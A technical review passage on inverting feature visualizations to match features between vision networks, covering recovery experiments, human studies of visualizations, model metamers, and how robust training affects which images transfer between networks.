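The errors after this correction are not directly comparable with GoogLeNet's 10°, because Reinbold and Westermann projected both the true and the recovered objective onto the remaining directions before measuring the angle between them. The angle therefore excludes any mistake in the removed directions, such as a wrong weight for the dead output.

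Two groups of images gave poor results even with the right directions removed. The calculation did not accurately recover the objectives of the unstable images, which fits the requirement that an image be at a peak. In the other group, the images were stable and the calculation recovered their objectives accurately, but they changed a lot in the second optimization. A notable part of their true objectives lay in the removed directions, so those directions must have had some influence on the images, although the method treats them as having none.

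The second group limits the usefulness of the SSIM check. All the badly recovered objectives had low SSIM, so a threshold would have excluded them, along with some correct answers. An unstable image therefore would not prove that a match between networks is wrong, though a stable one would be reassuring.

### Removing the cosine term

The most damaging results came from setting $k = 0$, which removes the cosine term from both the score that the image maximizes and the inversion. For the DenseNet, Reinbold and Westermann now used a block of convolution filters called dense3 and varied how many of its 342 filters they included. For SRNet, the network that sharpens images of surfaces, they used a layer of 64 filters.

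| Layer | Error with the cosine term | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, inception4c (512 filters) | about 10° | grows from 96 filters on; mostly close to 90° above 256 |
| DenseNet, dense3 (342 filters) | similar to GoogLeNet | moderate up to 160 filters; mostly 70° to 90° above 288 |
| SRNet, eighth block (64 filters) | at most 5° | below 20° |

An error of 90° is the worst possible, because a vector and its negative count as the same answer. Unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions also tend to be nearly perpendicular, so the errors in the larger layers are close to what guessing would give. With 160 DenseNet filters, the calculation still did much better than the feature response, and SSIM never fell below 0.89 when the images were optimized again.

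The number of filters probably matters because each additional filter gives the calculation more ways to find a combination with a nearly flat slope, while the slope for the true objective stays as small as the optimization made it. Once some accidental combination has a flatter slope than the true objective, the calculation returns that combination instead.

Discarding a few trivial directions from the bottom of the list would not bring the right answer to the top, because in the larger layers the true objectives were spread over many singular vectors instead of lying along the second or third.

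How each activation map was reduced to one number also mattered more without the cosine term. Reinbold and Westermann compared three methods on 80 DenseNet filters. Without the term, taking the maximum over small neighbourhoods and then averaging gave nearly perfect recovery, but plain averaging and using only the central activation failed. With the term, all three methods gave accurate results.

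These failures limit where the method applies, because feature visualizations are usually made with the plain score, without a cosine term. Even the network that produced an existing collection of such images could not reliably invert them in a layer as wide as GoogLeNet's.

### Whether the cosine term gives the answer away

The cosine term could make recovery look better than it is, because it pulls the recovered objective towards the feature response, which is already a rough approximation of the true objective.

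The calculation does more than return the activations. Its typical error in GoogLeNet was 10°, but would have been close to 45° if it had returned something close to the feature response. A pull towards the response cannot by itself make the answer more accurate than the response is, so the extra accuracy must have come from the slopes.

The pull toward the feature response can still exclude many wrong answers. In 512 dimensions, only a tiny fraction of directions lie within 45° of any given one, so preferring nearby candidates rejects almost all combinations whose slope is flat by accident. Reinbold and Westermann offer a similar explanation: the cosine term leaves feature visualization with fewer ways to produce an image, so the inversion can ignore objectives perpendicular to the response.

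Most likely, the activations narrow the search and the slopes then locate the answer. In the widest layers neither did well alone, with typical errors of about 45° for the activations and nearly 90° for the slopes. The slope figure comes from images made without the cosine term, so the two are only roughly comparable. Because Reinbold and Westermann changed $k$ in the score and in the inversion together, their results do not show how much of the benefit comes from more selective images and how much from the pull in the calculation.

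This matters for comparing networks because the pull is present for every image, including one that another network made and that isn't at a peak. The slopes may be uninformative for such an image, and the calculation could then return something close to the activations. The result would look plausible but add nothing to an ordinary comparison of activations.

### Different ways of describing the image

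The recovered objectives were equally accurate across three ways of representing the image during optimization. In the first, Reinbold and Westermann adjusted the colour values directly. In the second, they adjusted the image's Fourier coefficients, which are the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. In the third, they scaled these coefficients to favour broad, smooth patterns over fine ones. The images from GoogLeNet and DenseNet looked noticeably different in the three versions.

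According to *Feature Visualization*, such a change speeds up optimization in some directions and slows it in others, so the optimization may end at a different peak and produce a different picture, but the set of peaks stays the same. Recovery only requires that the image be at one of them. The result is therefore little evidence about image priors or random transformations, because these change what the image is optimized for.

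SRNet takes a map of surface directions, a depth map and a mask as input, rather than a colour photograph. The calculation still recovered all 64 target objectives to within 5°, so the method is not restricted to image classifiers. SRNet's layer may have been an easier case, though, because it has only 64 filters, and recovery in GoogLeNet and DenseNet without the cosine term worsened as the number of filters grew.

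### The images that the tests left out

The same network generated and inverted all of these images, using the same score for both steps. Under those conditions, feature visualization with a cosine term was nearly invertible in the layers tested, provided the image had reached a stable peak and the calculation excluded trivial directions.

Reinbold and Westermann generated their images without an image prior or random transformations, which puts their approach at the unconstrained end of the scale of methods in *Feature Visualization*. The images contained noise and checkerboard patterns, but they noted that the poor image quality did not harm recovery.

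That robustness complicates the larger proposal. If recovery works whether or not a person can recognize anything in the image, the information that identifies the feature may lie partly in the noise. An image could then reveal which of a network's filters it came from without depicting what that filter detects in photographs. The tests measured only whether the source filter could be identified.

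A recovery test on readable images would have been a natural next step, even within one network. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* contains such images for the same GoogLeNet layer that Reinbold and Westermann tested. Those images were made with a cosine term but also with random transformations. The calculation is not exact for such images, and the experiments do not show how quickly its accuracy would fall.

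Reinbold presents the method as a first step towards automating work that people had done by hand. To describe classes of features that recur across networks and tasks, other researchers had to compare and match a vast number of visualizations by eye. This requires images in which a person can recognize something.

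## Tests of whether a visualization shows what a filter detects

The 2020 proposal assumes that an image made for a feature shows what the feature detects in ordinary pictures. Tests on people and inside networks have mostly produced evidence against this assumption for visualizations made the standard way.

The argument for optimized images is that they can separate what excites a filter from what merely appears with it in photographs, such as a dog's eye from the face around it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) gives two reasons to doubt this. First, image priors and random transformations also influence the picture, so parts of it may not come from the filter. Second, knowing where a function reaches its maximum is usually not enough to describe the function.

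### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a filter's response should be able to predict how covering part of a picture changes that response. They took a photograph that strongly excites a filter in GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a plain 90 by 90 pixel square over a different part. They placed the square to keep the response as high as possible in one copy and to make it as low as possible in the other. Participants looked at nine reference images for the filter and then chose the copy they thought excited it more. Guessing would give 50 percent correct answers.

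The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers, and the filters came from nine layers. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference image, or none.

| Reference images | Online participants | The two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that excite the filter most | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 67% | 68% |
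| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Visualizations helped participants a little, but only as much as photographs did. Among the online participants, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Simple rules that ignore the filter came close to the participants' scores. Choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible was correct 63 percent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hid the area with less contrast.

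People who saw visualizations also agreed less with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, pairs of participants scored 0.14 with visualizations and 0.33 with photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people take more consistent information from photographs because photographs are more familiar.

The task was hard, which could hide a small advantage of one kind of image over another. A square of fixed size cannot exactly cover the part of the picture that matters, and for some photographs the two copies produced similar responses. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference between those responses. But visualizations had no advantage in an easier task either. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, participants chose which of two different photographs excited a filter more, and they did better with photographs as references than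 with visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated that comparison online and got the same result.

In the 2020 proposal, a second network, not a person, receives the image, and it might use information that people overlook. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the image lacks this information, but it does remove one reason to expect it there, which is the impression that optimized images make the cause of a response obvious.

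### Later studies with people

Newer visualizations are somewhat easier to use. MACO, a method from 2023, treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. It fixes the strengths of the patterns at values typical of photographs and optimizes only how they line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO that closely followed the 2021 design, with 174 participants and three networks. Some participants saw the older visualizations, some saw one of two versions of MACO, and a control group saw none. Both the kind of visualization and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly. No group saw photographs in place of visualizations, so the test did not show whether MACO works better than photographs.

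If one network's visualizations are clearer than another's, someone comparing them by eye may see a concept in only one network even though both have learned it.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in a common test of how understandable a network's filters are. Participants in that test see images that strongly excite a filter and images that barely excite it, then pick which of two new images excites it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the filter. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but it was 60.0 percent for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, apparently because participants could use the barely exciting images to rule out the wrong answer.

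An earlier study had put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, 83 percent to 80. Measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead, with about 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. This criticism applies less to the covered-patch experiment, which showed no barely exciting references and measured its own baseline.

Colin and colleagues then ran a different test with 377 participants and six vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Participants clicked where in a new photograph they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a network of similar size trained without labels. Participants were still most confident when describing DINOv2's features.

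All participants saw a MACO visualization together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature responded in them, so the scores don't isolate the visualization's contribution or overturn the 2021 finding that photographs work equally well. Colin and colleagues suggest that networks like DINOv2, for which scores were low, may learn effective features that people can't readily make sense of. People would struggle to match those features by eye, but a calculation like Reinbold and Westermann's doesn't require anyone to name them.

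### Different paths through the network

Researchers can test, without human participants, whether a network processes a visualization the way it processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this with GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They visualized the units of the last layer because each is known to stand for one class, such as cats. A good visualization of the cat unit should contain cat features, so it should activate much the same filters on its way through the network as photographs of cats do.

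For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce, which measures how similarly the activations are ordered from weakest to strongest. They then rescaled the correlations so that 1 is the average for photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cat photographs correlate at 0.5, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph at 0.3, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization at 0.32. The visualization scores 0.1 because 0.32 is a tenth of the way from 0.3 to 0.5.

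The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. There, a cat visualization produced activations about as dissimilar to those from cat photographs as to those from photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third. Other ways of measuring similarity gave the same result.

The gap extends beyond the earliest layers to the middle ones, where *Feature Visualization* had found units for object parts. The visualization therefore seems to activate the cat unit largely through patterns that do not occur in photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept that differences in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can differ from a photograph in its edges and colours and still show a cat.

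The test covers class units and one standard method of making visualizations. It is harder to run on a filter in the middle of a network, because nobody knows in advance what that filter detects. But Reinbold and Westermann's images are unlikely to do better, because they were made without an image prior or random transformations to suppress noise.

Images that start from a photograph instead of noise do much better on this check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) alters a photograph to increase a feature's response. Some of the resulting images correlated with photographs more highly than photographs correlate with each other. When strong constraints kept the image close to natural images, the scores were excellent in early layers but worse in later ones.

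Geirhos and colleagues present a high score on this check as a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. An unaltered photograph of a cat would score about 1 without showing which part of the cat matters, which is what optimized images were meant to reveal. They also showed that anyone able to alter a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses about a network, not to confirm them.

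### What a peak leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even a perfect visualization guarantees very little about a unit's response to other images. They treat the unit as a function $f$ that assigns every possible image a response between 0 and 1. The visualization provides the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with those two values. They then ask how well anyone could use this information to predict the response to another image.

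Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values of $f$ is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no way of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a smaller error if $f$ may be any function, any neural network, or any network trained to minimize its errors on a set of examples. For every such function there is another of the same kind with exactly the same visualization, and for that one the prediction misses by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that no interpretation can even guarantee to tell whether the response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

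Restricting the functions helps surprisingly little. Take an image with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and a response that is just a weighted sum:

$$f(p_1, p_2) = a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_2, \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

Whatever $a$ is, the response is highest, at 1, when both pixels are white and lowest, at 0, when both are black, so the visualization is always the same. But the response to an image with only the first pixel white is $a$, which could be nearly 0 or nearly 1. With a single pixel, the two extremes would be enough to predict every response, because two points determine a straight line. Apart from such one-dimensional cases and constant functions, Geirhos and colleagues found reliable predictions only for functions whose rate of change has a known, low maximum, and only for the weaker goal.

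These worst-case results cover every possible image, including ones that look like static, and assume that the user has no photographs and only one image per extreme. They don't show whether predictions from visualizations are often wrong for photographs of ordinary things, which experiments would have to test.

Still, the argument applies directly to comparing two networks. Suppose $f$ is a feature in A and the other function, which has the same visualization, is a feature in B. Under the 2020 proposal, the two would count as the same concept because one image is optimal for both, although their responses to other images may have little in common. Reinbold and Westermann objected that matching activations on photographs ignores where the peaks are, but a comparison based on peaks ignores how the features respond everywhere else.

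### Filters that respond to unrelated things

The gap is widest for filters that respond to several concepts. *VITAL* gives examples from the classifier ResNet50, where one channel responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and race cars, and a third to abacuses and bell peppers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has filters, so several features share a filter.

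Optimization tends to bring out only one of the meanings because it rewards a strong response, not a complete description. If burritos could raise a hypothetical channel's response to 9 and dog bodies only to 7, optimization would favor an image of burritos. Starting again from different noise may not help. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) cites an earlier finding that different random starts usually led to the same final image.

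A visualization can also mix several kinds of input. The bell pepper unit in the network that Nguyen and colleagues studied has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, whole or cut open. Ordinary optimization doesn't fix which kind appears, so different areas of the image can develop towards different kinds, leaving an image that combines colours and fragments that don't belong together.

They addressed this by choosing the starting points:

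1. Collect the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record the activations they produce in a late layer.
2. Sort the photographs into ten groups with similar activations.
3. Average the 15 photographs closest to the centre of each group.
4. Run activation maximization from each of these blurry averages instead of from noise.

The grocery store unit then produced separate images of rows of fruit, a checkout scene and a shop front seen from the car park. For filters in hidden layers, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 photographs or parts of photographs that activated the filter most. They found several kinds of image at every level of the network, with more kinds in later layers.

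When comparing networks, using a single image per filter could give a match that is only half right. An image made for the burrito-and-dog channel in A might lead to a burrito filter in B, and we would miss the link with dogs. Using several images per filter would suit the inversion fairly well, because the flat slope it requires occurs at every local peak, not only the highest one. The burrito image and the dog image should both lead back to the same channel when inverted in A, but they could lead to two different filters when inverted in B, which would show that B detects burritos and dogs separately. Because the starting points come from photographs, this approach could still miss a meaning that the photographs don't contain.

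Recent work often avoids the problem by studying directions among filters instead of single filters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For most of their transformers, Colin and colleagues obtained 7,680 features this way, ten times the number of activations at each position. Each feature is meant to have one meaning and corresponds to a weighted combination of the original units, which a target objective can also express.

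### Matching the activations of photographs

*VITAL* aims to make more faithful images by matching the activations of reference photographs, usually 50 of them, instead of maximizing a response. It sorts a channel's values and the reference values by size, then pairs them by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 3, 0 and 8 at three positions, and the reference values are 1, 4 and 5. The target for 8 is then 5, the target for 3 is 4, and the target for 0 is 1. The optimization changes the pixels to bring each value closer to its target. This controls how often strong responses occur but not where. An image filled with twenty copies of a dog's eye gets a poor score, because photographs of dogs rarely produce so many strong responses in the eye channel.

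Matching the visualization to photographs would also reproduce things that accompany the feature, such as the grass behind a bird. For filters inside the network, *VITAL* therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much the activation contributes to the filter's response. If the filter responds to the beak, activations caused by the grass get little weight.

One evaluation showed class visualizations to CLIP, a separate network trained on images with captions, and counted how often CLIP named the right class among the 1,000 in the ImageNet collection:

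| Images | Made for ResNet50 | Made for DenseNet121 | Made for the transformer ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VITAL* | 66.6% | 58.7% | 68.2% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Standard visualization | 6.7% | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Photographs, for comparison | 69.1% | 70.6% | 64.8% |

Even the network used to generate the images often misclassified those made with the older methods. ResNet50 assigned only 29 percent of its MACO images to the class they were made for, compared with 99.9 percent of the *VITAL* images.

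Part of this success comes from the reference photographs. When *VITAL* added 20 pictures of other classes to the reference set for ResNet50, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting visualizations fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent, while ResNet50 still recognized 99.9 percent of them. Whether a viewer can recognize a visualization therefore depends partly on the choice of photographs, so a recognizable image is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

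Class units are also the easy case, since their meaning is known. For filters inside ResNet50, the team compared the responses to generated images with the responses to the 50 photographs that excite the filter most. Their score corresponds to the chance that a generated image produces the stronger response. Across 90 filters, it was 0.56 for *VITAL*, 0.31 for standard visualization and 0.26 for MACO. The low scores for the two older methods are odd, because their images are made to maximize the response, and Geirhos and colleagues found that visualizations usually produce much larger activations than photographs. The settings used for the older methods may have put them at a disadvantage.

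Two human studies also favoured *VITAL*. In the first, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a class name or a set of reference photographs, and described other images in their own words. *VITAL* did best on all three tasks. The rating against reference photographs favours *VITAL* because it optimizes images to resemble such photographs. The free descriptions are therefore better evidence, though they covered only class units.

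The second study asked 42 people to choose between two pictures, following the 2021 protocol. For nine filters inside the network, participants were right 95.2 percent of the time with *VITAL*, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with standard visualization. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case the lead over MACO would be eight answers. Even the standard method scored far above the 67 percent of 2021, so the questions were probably easier. The results also include no group that saw photographs and no group that saw no images. *VITAL* is likely an improvement on earlier visualizations, but nobody has yet shown that people learn more about a filter from it than from photographs.

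Its developers also acknowledge that complicated scenes such as an ambulance come out badly, that some animals have an unrealistic structure, and that participants had little confidence in some of the images for inner filters.

### The price for inversion

Better images are harder to invert. Reinbold and Westermann's calculation assumes that an image was optimized for a simple score. *VITAL* images are not, so any feature the calculation returned for one might be wrong. They are also slow to make. *VITAL* reports two to three minutes per inner filter, so a layer of 512 filters would take 17 to 26 hours.

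*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) moves further from the simple score. It generates realistic images for a chosen unit by adjusting the internal code of an image generator. It doesn't optimize each image, so there is no peak in the unit's activation to look for.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give up the single best image altogether. They criticize both MACO and *VITAL* for artifacts that come from their constraints, and propose drawing many images from a distribution that favours natural images with a strong response:

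$$q(I) = \frac{p(I)\, e^{\beta s(I)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(I)$ is the probability of image $I$ among natural images, $s(I)$ is the feature's response, $\beta$ sets how strongly the response counts, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They sampled the images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and tested the approach on DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

In principle, this formula would allow another kind of inversion. Reinbold and Westermann defined the answer as the feature most likely to have produced the image. For a given image and a fixed $\beta$, $p(I)$ is the same for every candidate feature, so the most likely feature is the one with the largest $\beta s(I) - \log Z$. The term $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta s}$ over natural images, so the best candidate responds strongly to this image compared with its responses to natural images in general. Estimating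 that average would require a large set of photographs, or a generator trained on one, and the 2020 proposal was meant to avoid depending on such a set.

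## Showing one network images made for another

The inversion can match features between two networks only if an image from network A is at or near a peak in network B. Reinbold and Westermann doubted that images would carry over this well as long as the score remains sensitive to noise and fine detail.

### An answer without a match

The calculation returns a feature even for an image that is nowhere near a peak, as an invented case shows. Suppose a layer of B has two filters and the image has two pixels. Brightening the first pixel raises only the first filter's response, brightening the second raises only the second filter's, and both rates are 1, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The image from A produces the response $\bar{\mathbf{y}} = (0.6, 0.8)$ in B, and $k = 2$. The matrix whose flattest direction gives the answer is then

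$$Z\,D\mathbf{y} = Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{2}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.76 & -0.32 \\ -0.32 & 0.573 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix shrinks $(0.6, 0.8)$ to a third of its length and leaves the perpendicular vector $(0.8, -0.6)$ unchanged, so its singular values are 1/3 and 1. The calculation therefore returns $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is the feature response itself.

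At a peak, the smallest singular value would be 0. In this case no target objective makes the image an optimum. Even for the returned objective, brightening the two pixels in the ratio 3 to 4 increases the response and keeps the cosine at 1, so the score continues to rise.

Without the cosine term, both singular values would be 1, and every combination of the two filters would fit equally badly. The preference for $(0.6, 0.8)$ comes entirely from the assumed $k$, not from the slopes.

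The size of the smallest singular value is a poor warning. If B's filters responded a hundred times more weakly, the singular values would be 0.0033 and 0.01, but the image would be no closer to a peak. Optimizing the image again in B and measuring the change with SSIM would give a better, though not infallible, warning.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full step from A to B. A smaller test would be easy to set up by training a copy of A for slightly longer. Most filters would probably keep their places, so the correct matches would be known, and one could measure how quickly recovery gets worse as the copy diverges from A.

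The closest experiments make images with one network and measure how other networks respond to them. The inversion requires more than a sensible response from B, since the image must also be at one of B's peaks. But if B doesn't respond sensibly to the images, the inversion has little chance of working.

### Images that only one network recognizes

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and changed it until a chosen layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a photograph. They call the resulting inverted image a model metamer. In research on human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same to people.

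With $a$ for the layer's activations on the photograph and $a'$ for its activations on the new image, the optimization minimizes

$$\frac{\|a' - a\|}{\|a\|}.$$

They accepted an image only if the two sets of activations were far more alike than those for random pairs of photographs and the network assigned the image to the same class as the photograph. They used no image prior because it would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure.

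Once the activations in one layer match, those in all later layers match too, because they receive the same input, but earlier layers may differ. An inverted image can therefore produce the same late activations through different early ones, much as Geirhos and colleagues found for visualizations of class units.

Feather and colleagues first asked people to assign each inverted image to one of 16 categories. Across ten visual networks, people recognized the images made from early layers but did little better than chance on those from the latest layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks themselves recognized these images as well as the original photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

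Feather and colleagues then showed each network's inverted images to the 28 or 29 other networks and recorded how often those networks classified them correctly. Other networks generally failed to recognize the late-layer images of a standard ResNet50. The researchers conclude that each network has invariances of its own, meaning that it is unaffected by certain image changes that affect other networks. An image optimized with that network can contain any of these changes.

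Whether people could recognize an image was a good predictor of whether other networks could. Across the layers of all the networks, the two recognition rates had a correlation of at least 0.86, for both visual and speech recognition networks. Readability is therefore important for the 2020 proposal, even though no person has to look at the image. Reinbold and Westermann's recovery tests succeeded with noisy images because the noise came from the same network that inverted them. A second network would probably recover much less from those images.

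### Where the noise comes from

Many convolutional networks shrink their feature maps by keeping only every second or fourth position. Unless the network smooths the map first, fine patterns can appear as coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Feather and colleagues modified the classifier AlexNet so that it smooths before it skips positions. Other networks recognized images made for the modified network's intermediate layers better than those made for ordinary AlexNet's, but images made for the final layers improved little. The intermediate-layer result supports the idea that some of the noise in visualizations comes from skipping and pooling.

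Feather and colleagues also tried an image prior, the kind of remedy Reinbold and Westermann had in mind. They penalized roughness while making images from AlexNet, and people recognized the results more often. This helped less than changing how the network was trained, and the images remained far less recognizable than photographs. They tested these images only on people, but the close agreement between people and networks suggests that smoother images would also transfer somewhat better to other networks.

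The more effective change was adversarial training, which produces adversarial examples, photographs altered just enough to fool the network, and teaches the network to classify them correctly. For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, the alteration is

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x + \delta), y) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the network, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its error and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration. A common setting for large photographs is $\epsilon = 3$, with size measured as the length of the vector of all pixel changes. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that is a change of about two of the 255 brightness levels in every value. Networks trained this way are called robust.

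Robust networks have learned to ignore many faint patterns, so an optimizer has to put stronger ones into the image. People and other networks recognized images made by inverting robust networks much more often than images made by inverting standard ones. Training with random alterations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not help. Feather and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes some of the invariances peculiar to a network. If it only replaced them with new ones, other networks would still not have recognized the images.

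Among 25 robust networks, however, resistance to alterations correlated only weakly (0.31) with how well people recognized the final-layer images, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Something about the training other than robustness itself seems to help make the images recognizable.

### A score for each direction

Recognizing the right category is a coarse test, since an image could lose most of its detail and still look like a dog. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compared the representations themselves. They took a set of photographs $X$, used network A to make inverted images $X'$ of them, and measured how similarly network B represents the two sets. They repeated this with $n$ sets of inverted images and averaged the results:

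$$\text{STIR}(B \mid A) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CKA}\big(B(X),\, B(X'_i)\big).$$

STIR (similarity through inverted representations) uses CKA to compare B's representations of the photographs with B's representations of the inverted images, whereas CKA normally compares two networks' representations of the same photographs. A represents the inverted images and the photographs almost identically, and the score is high if B does too.

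Unlike ordinary CKA, the score depends on the direction of the comparison. Nanda and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that produces the same output for every image. Any change to an image that leaves another network's output the same also leaves this network's output the same, but the reverse is not true. When comparing features, an image made for network A may therefore work well in network B even if images made for B are useless in A.

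Pairs of ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and compared at the layer before the output, using 1,000 photographs. The table also shows how often the two networks predicted the same class for an inverted image.

| Images made for | Images shown to | STIR | Same prediction | Ordinary CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First standard network | Second standard network | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.967 |
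| Second standard network | First standard network | 0.605 | 0.521 | 0.967 |
| First robust network | Second robust network | 0.939 | 0.901 | 0.937 |
| Second robust network | First robust network | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.937 |
| Standard network | Robust network | 0.405 | 0.140 | 0.536 |
| Robust network | Standard network | 0.509 | 0.555 | 0.536 |

The two standard networks appear nearly identical on photographs, with a CKA of 0.967, but each represents the other's inverted images quite differently from the photographs. This result favors the 2020 proposal in one respect, because it supports Reinbold and Westermann's complaint that activations on photographs can overstate how much two networks have in common. But it also counts against the proposal, because it suggests that images made with one standard network transfer poorly to another, even when the two differ only in their starting weights.

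Robust networks do far better in both directions. When two networks differ in robustness, images from the more robust one transfer better. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this with a third kind of network, which had a weaker form of adversarial training. Images from the strongly trained network scored 0.93 on the weakly trained one, compared with 0.86 in the other direction. It would therefore be sensible for an experiment on feature translation to make the images with the more robust network.

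In standard networks, the early layers shared more invariances than the late ones. This held for both ResNet18 and VGG16, an older design without ResNet's shortcut connections. Adversarial training raised the late layers almost to the level of the early ones. The same pattern appeared when one network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the other the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Reinbold and Westermann hoped to compare networks trained on different data, and this result is encouraging, at least where the features of interest are in early layers.

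Similar designs also helped, as standard ResNets of different depths scored highly with one another. Adversarial training gave even ResNets and VGG networks high scores with each other, but both networks had to have the same type of training. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet18 with three methods that made it about equally robust. Networks trained with different methods mostly had moderate scores, around 0.5, so two robust networks can evidently resist the same alterations in different ways.

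All these scores are for inverted images that started from random pixels. Nanda and colleagues also made worst-case images, which A represents like the photograph and B represents as differently as possible. The score dropped below 0.1 for every pair, including the two robust networks, so even networks that normally agree represent some images very differently. Feature visualization does not search for such images, so the ordinary score is the better guide to what it would produce, but the procedure does not exclude them.

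### Matching several networks at once

If each network has its own peculiarities, an image that works for several networks should contain fewer of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by optimizing each inverted image with several networks in turn, switching every ten steps for 40,000 steps in total. They used four groups of networks. One contained four convolutional networks, another contained four vision transformers, and the remaining two contained robust versions of such networks. They made images from layers at 20, 50 and 80 percent of each network's depth and showed them to about 25 networks not used in the optimization.

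On average, the other networks recognized 48 percent of the early-layer images, 55 percent of the middle-layer images and 42 percent of the late-layer images. The spread among the networks was more than 20 percentage points around each average. Recognition of late-layer images had been below 20 percent in most earlier experiments, but the gain came with rather low recognition of early-layer images.

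The results also depended on the kind of network. Groups of convolutional networks, standard or robust, produced late-layer images that other networks recognized well. Images from the standard transformers looked unnatural, and other networks did not recognize them well. Images from the robust transformers looked very natural, but other networks often failed to recognize them. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve the overall texture of a photograph but lose finer details that convolutional networks rely on. A natural appearance does not guarantee that other networks will recognize an image. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found was with people's ability to name what is in the image, a stricter test than whether it looks natural.

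This remedy is hard to apply to the 2020 proposal. For an inverted image, each network's own response to the original photograph serves as the target. A feature of A has no such target in B, because the comparison is meant to find B's matching feature. Making one image of a feature that fits several networks would require matching their features first.

### Whether robust networks converge

Robust networks share more invariances, and some researchers have proposed that they learn essentially the same thing. Jones and colleagues argued in 2022 that robust networks trained for the same task develop similar representations whatever their design, starting weights or training settings, or in their words, "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". If this were true, a feature in one robust network should nearly always have a counterpart in another, and the main difficulty would be finding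 it.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the claim more widely. Jones and colleagues had relied heavily on CKA and used only ImageNet. The new study used photographs from the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks included standard ones and robust ones with $\epsilon$ of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3. For the smaller CIFAR-10 images, the largest $\epsilon$ was 1.

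Alongside CKA, they used three other measures to compare the layer before the output:

- Procrustes similarity rotates one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.
- Jaccard similarity takes the ten images that each network represents as most similar to a given image and divides the number the networks have in common by the number of different images in the two lists. If five of ten are the same, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
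- Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of representations.

The networks received both ordinary photographs and inverted images. Each inverted image started as a photograph of a different class from the target photograph and was changed until network A represented it like the target. Inverted images can separate features that usually appear together. When the target was a fish against a dark background, inversion using the robust networks added fins and scaly texture to the starting photograph but not the dark background, so the inverted image showed which parts of the target these networks relied on.

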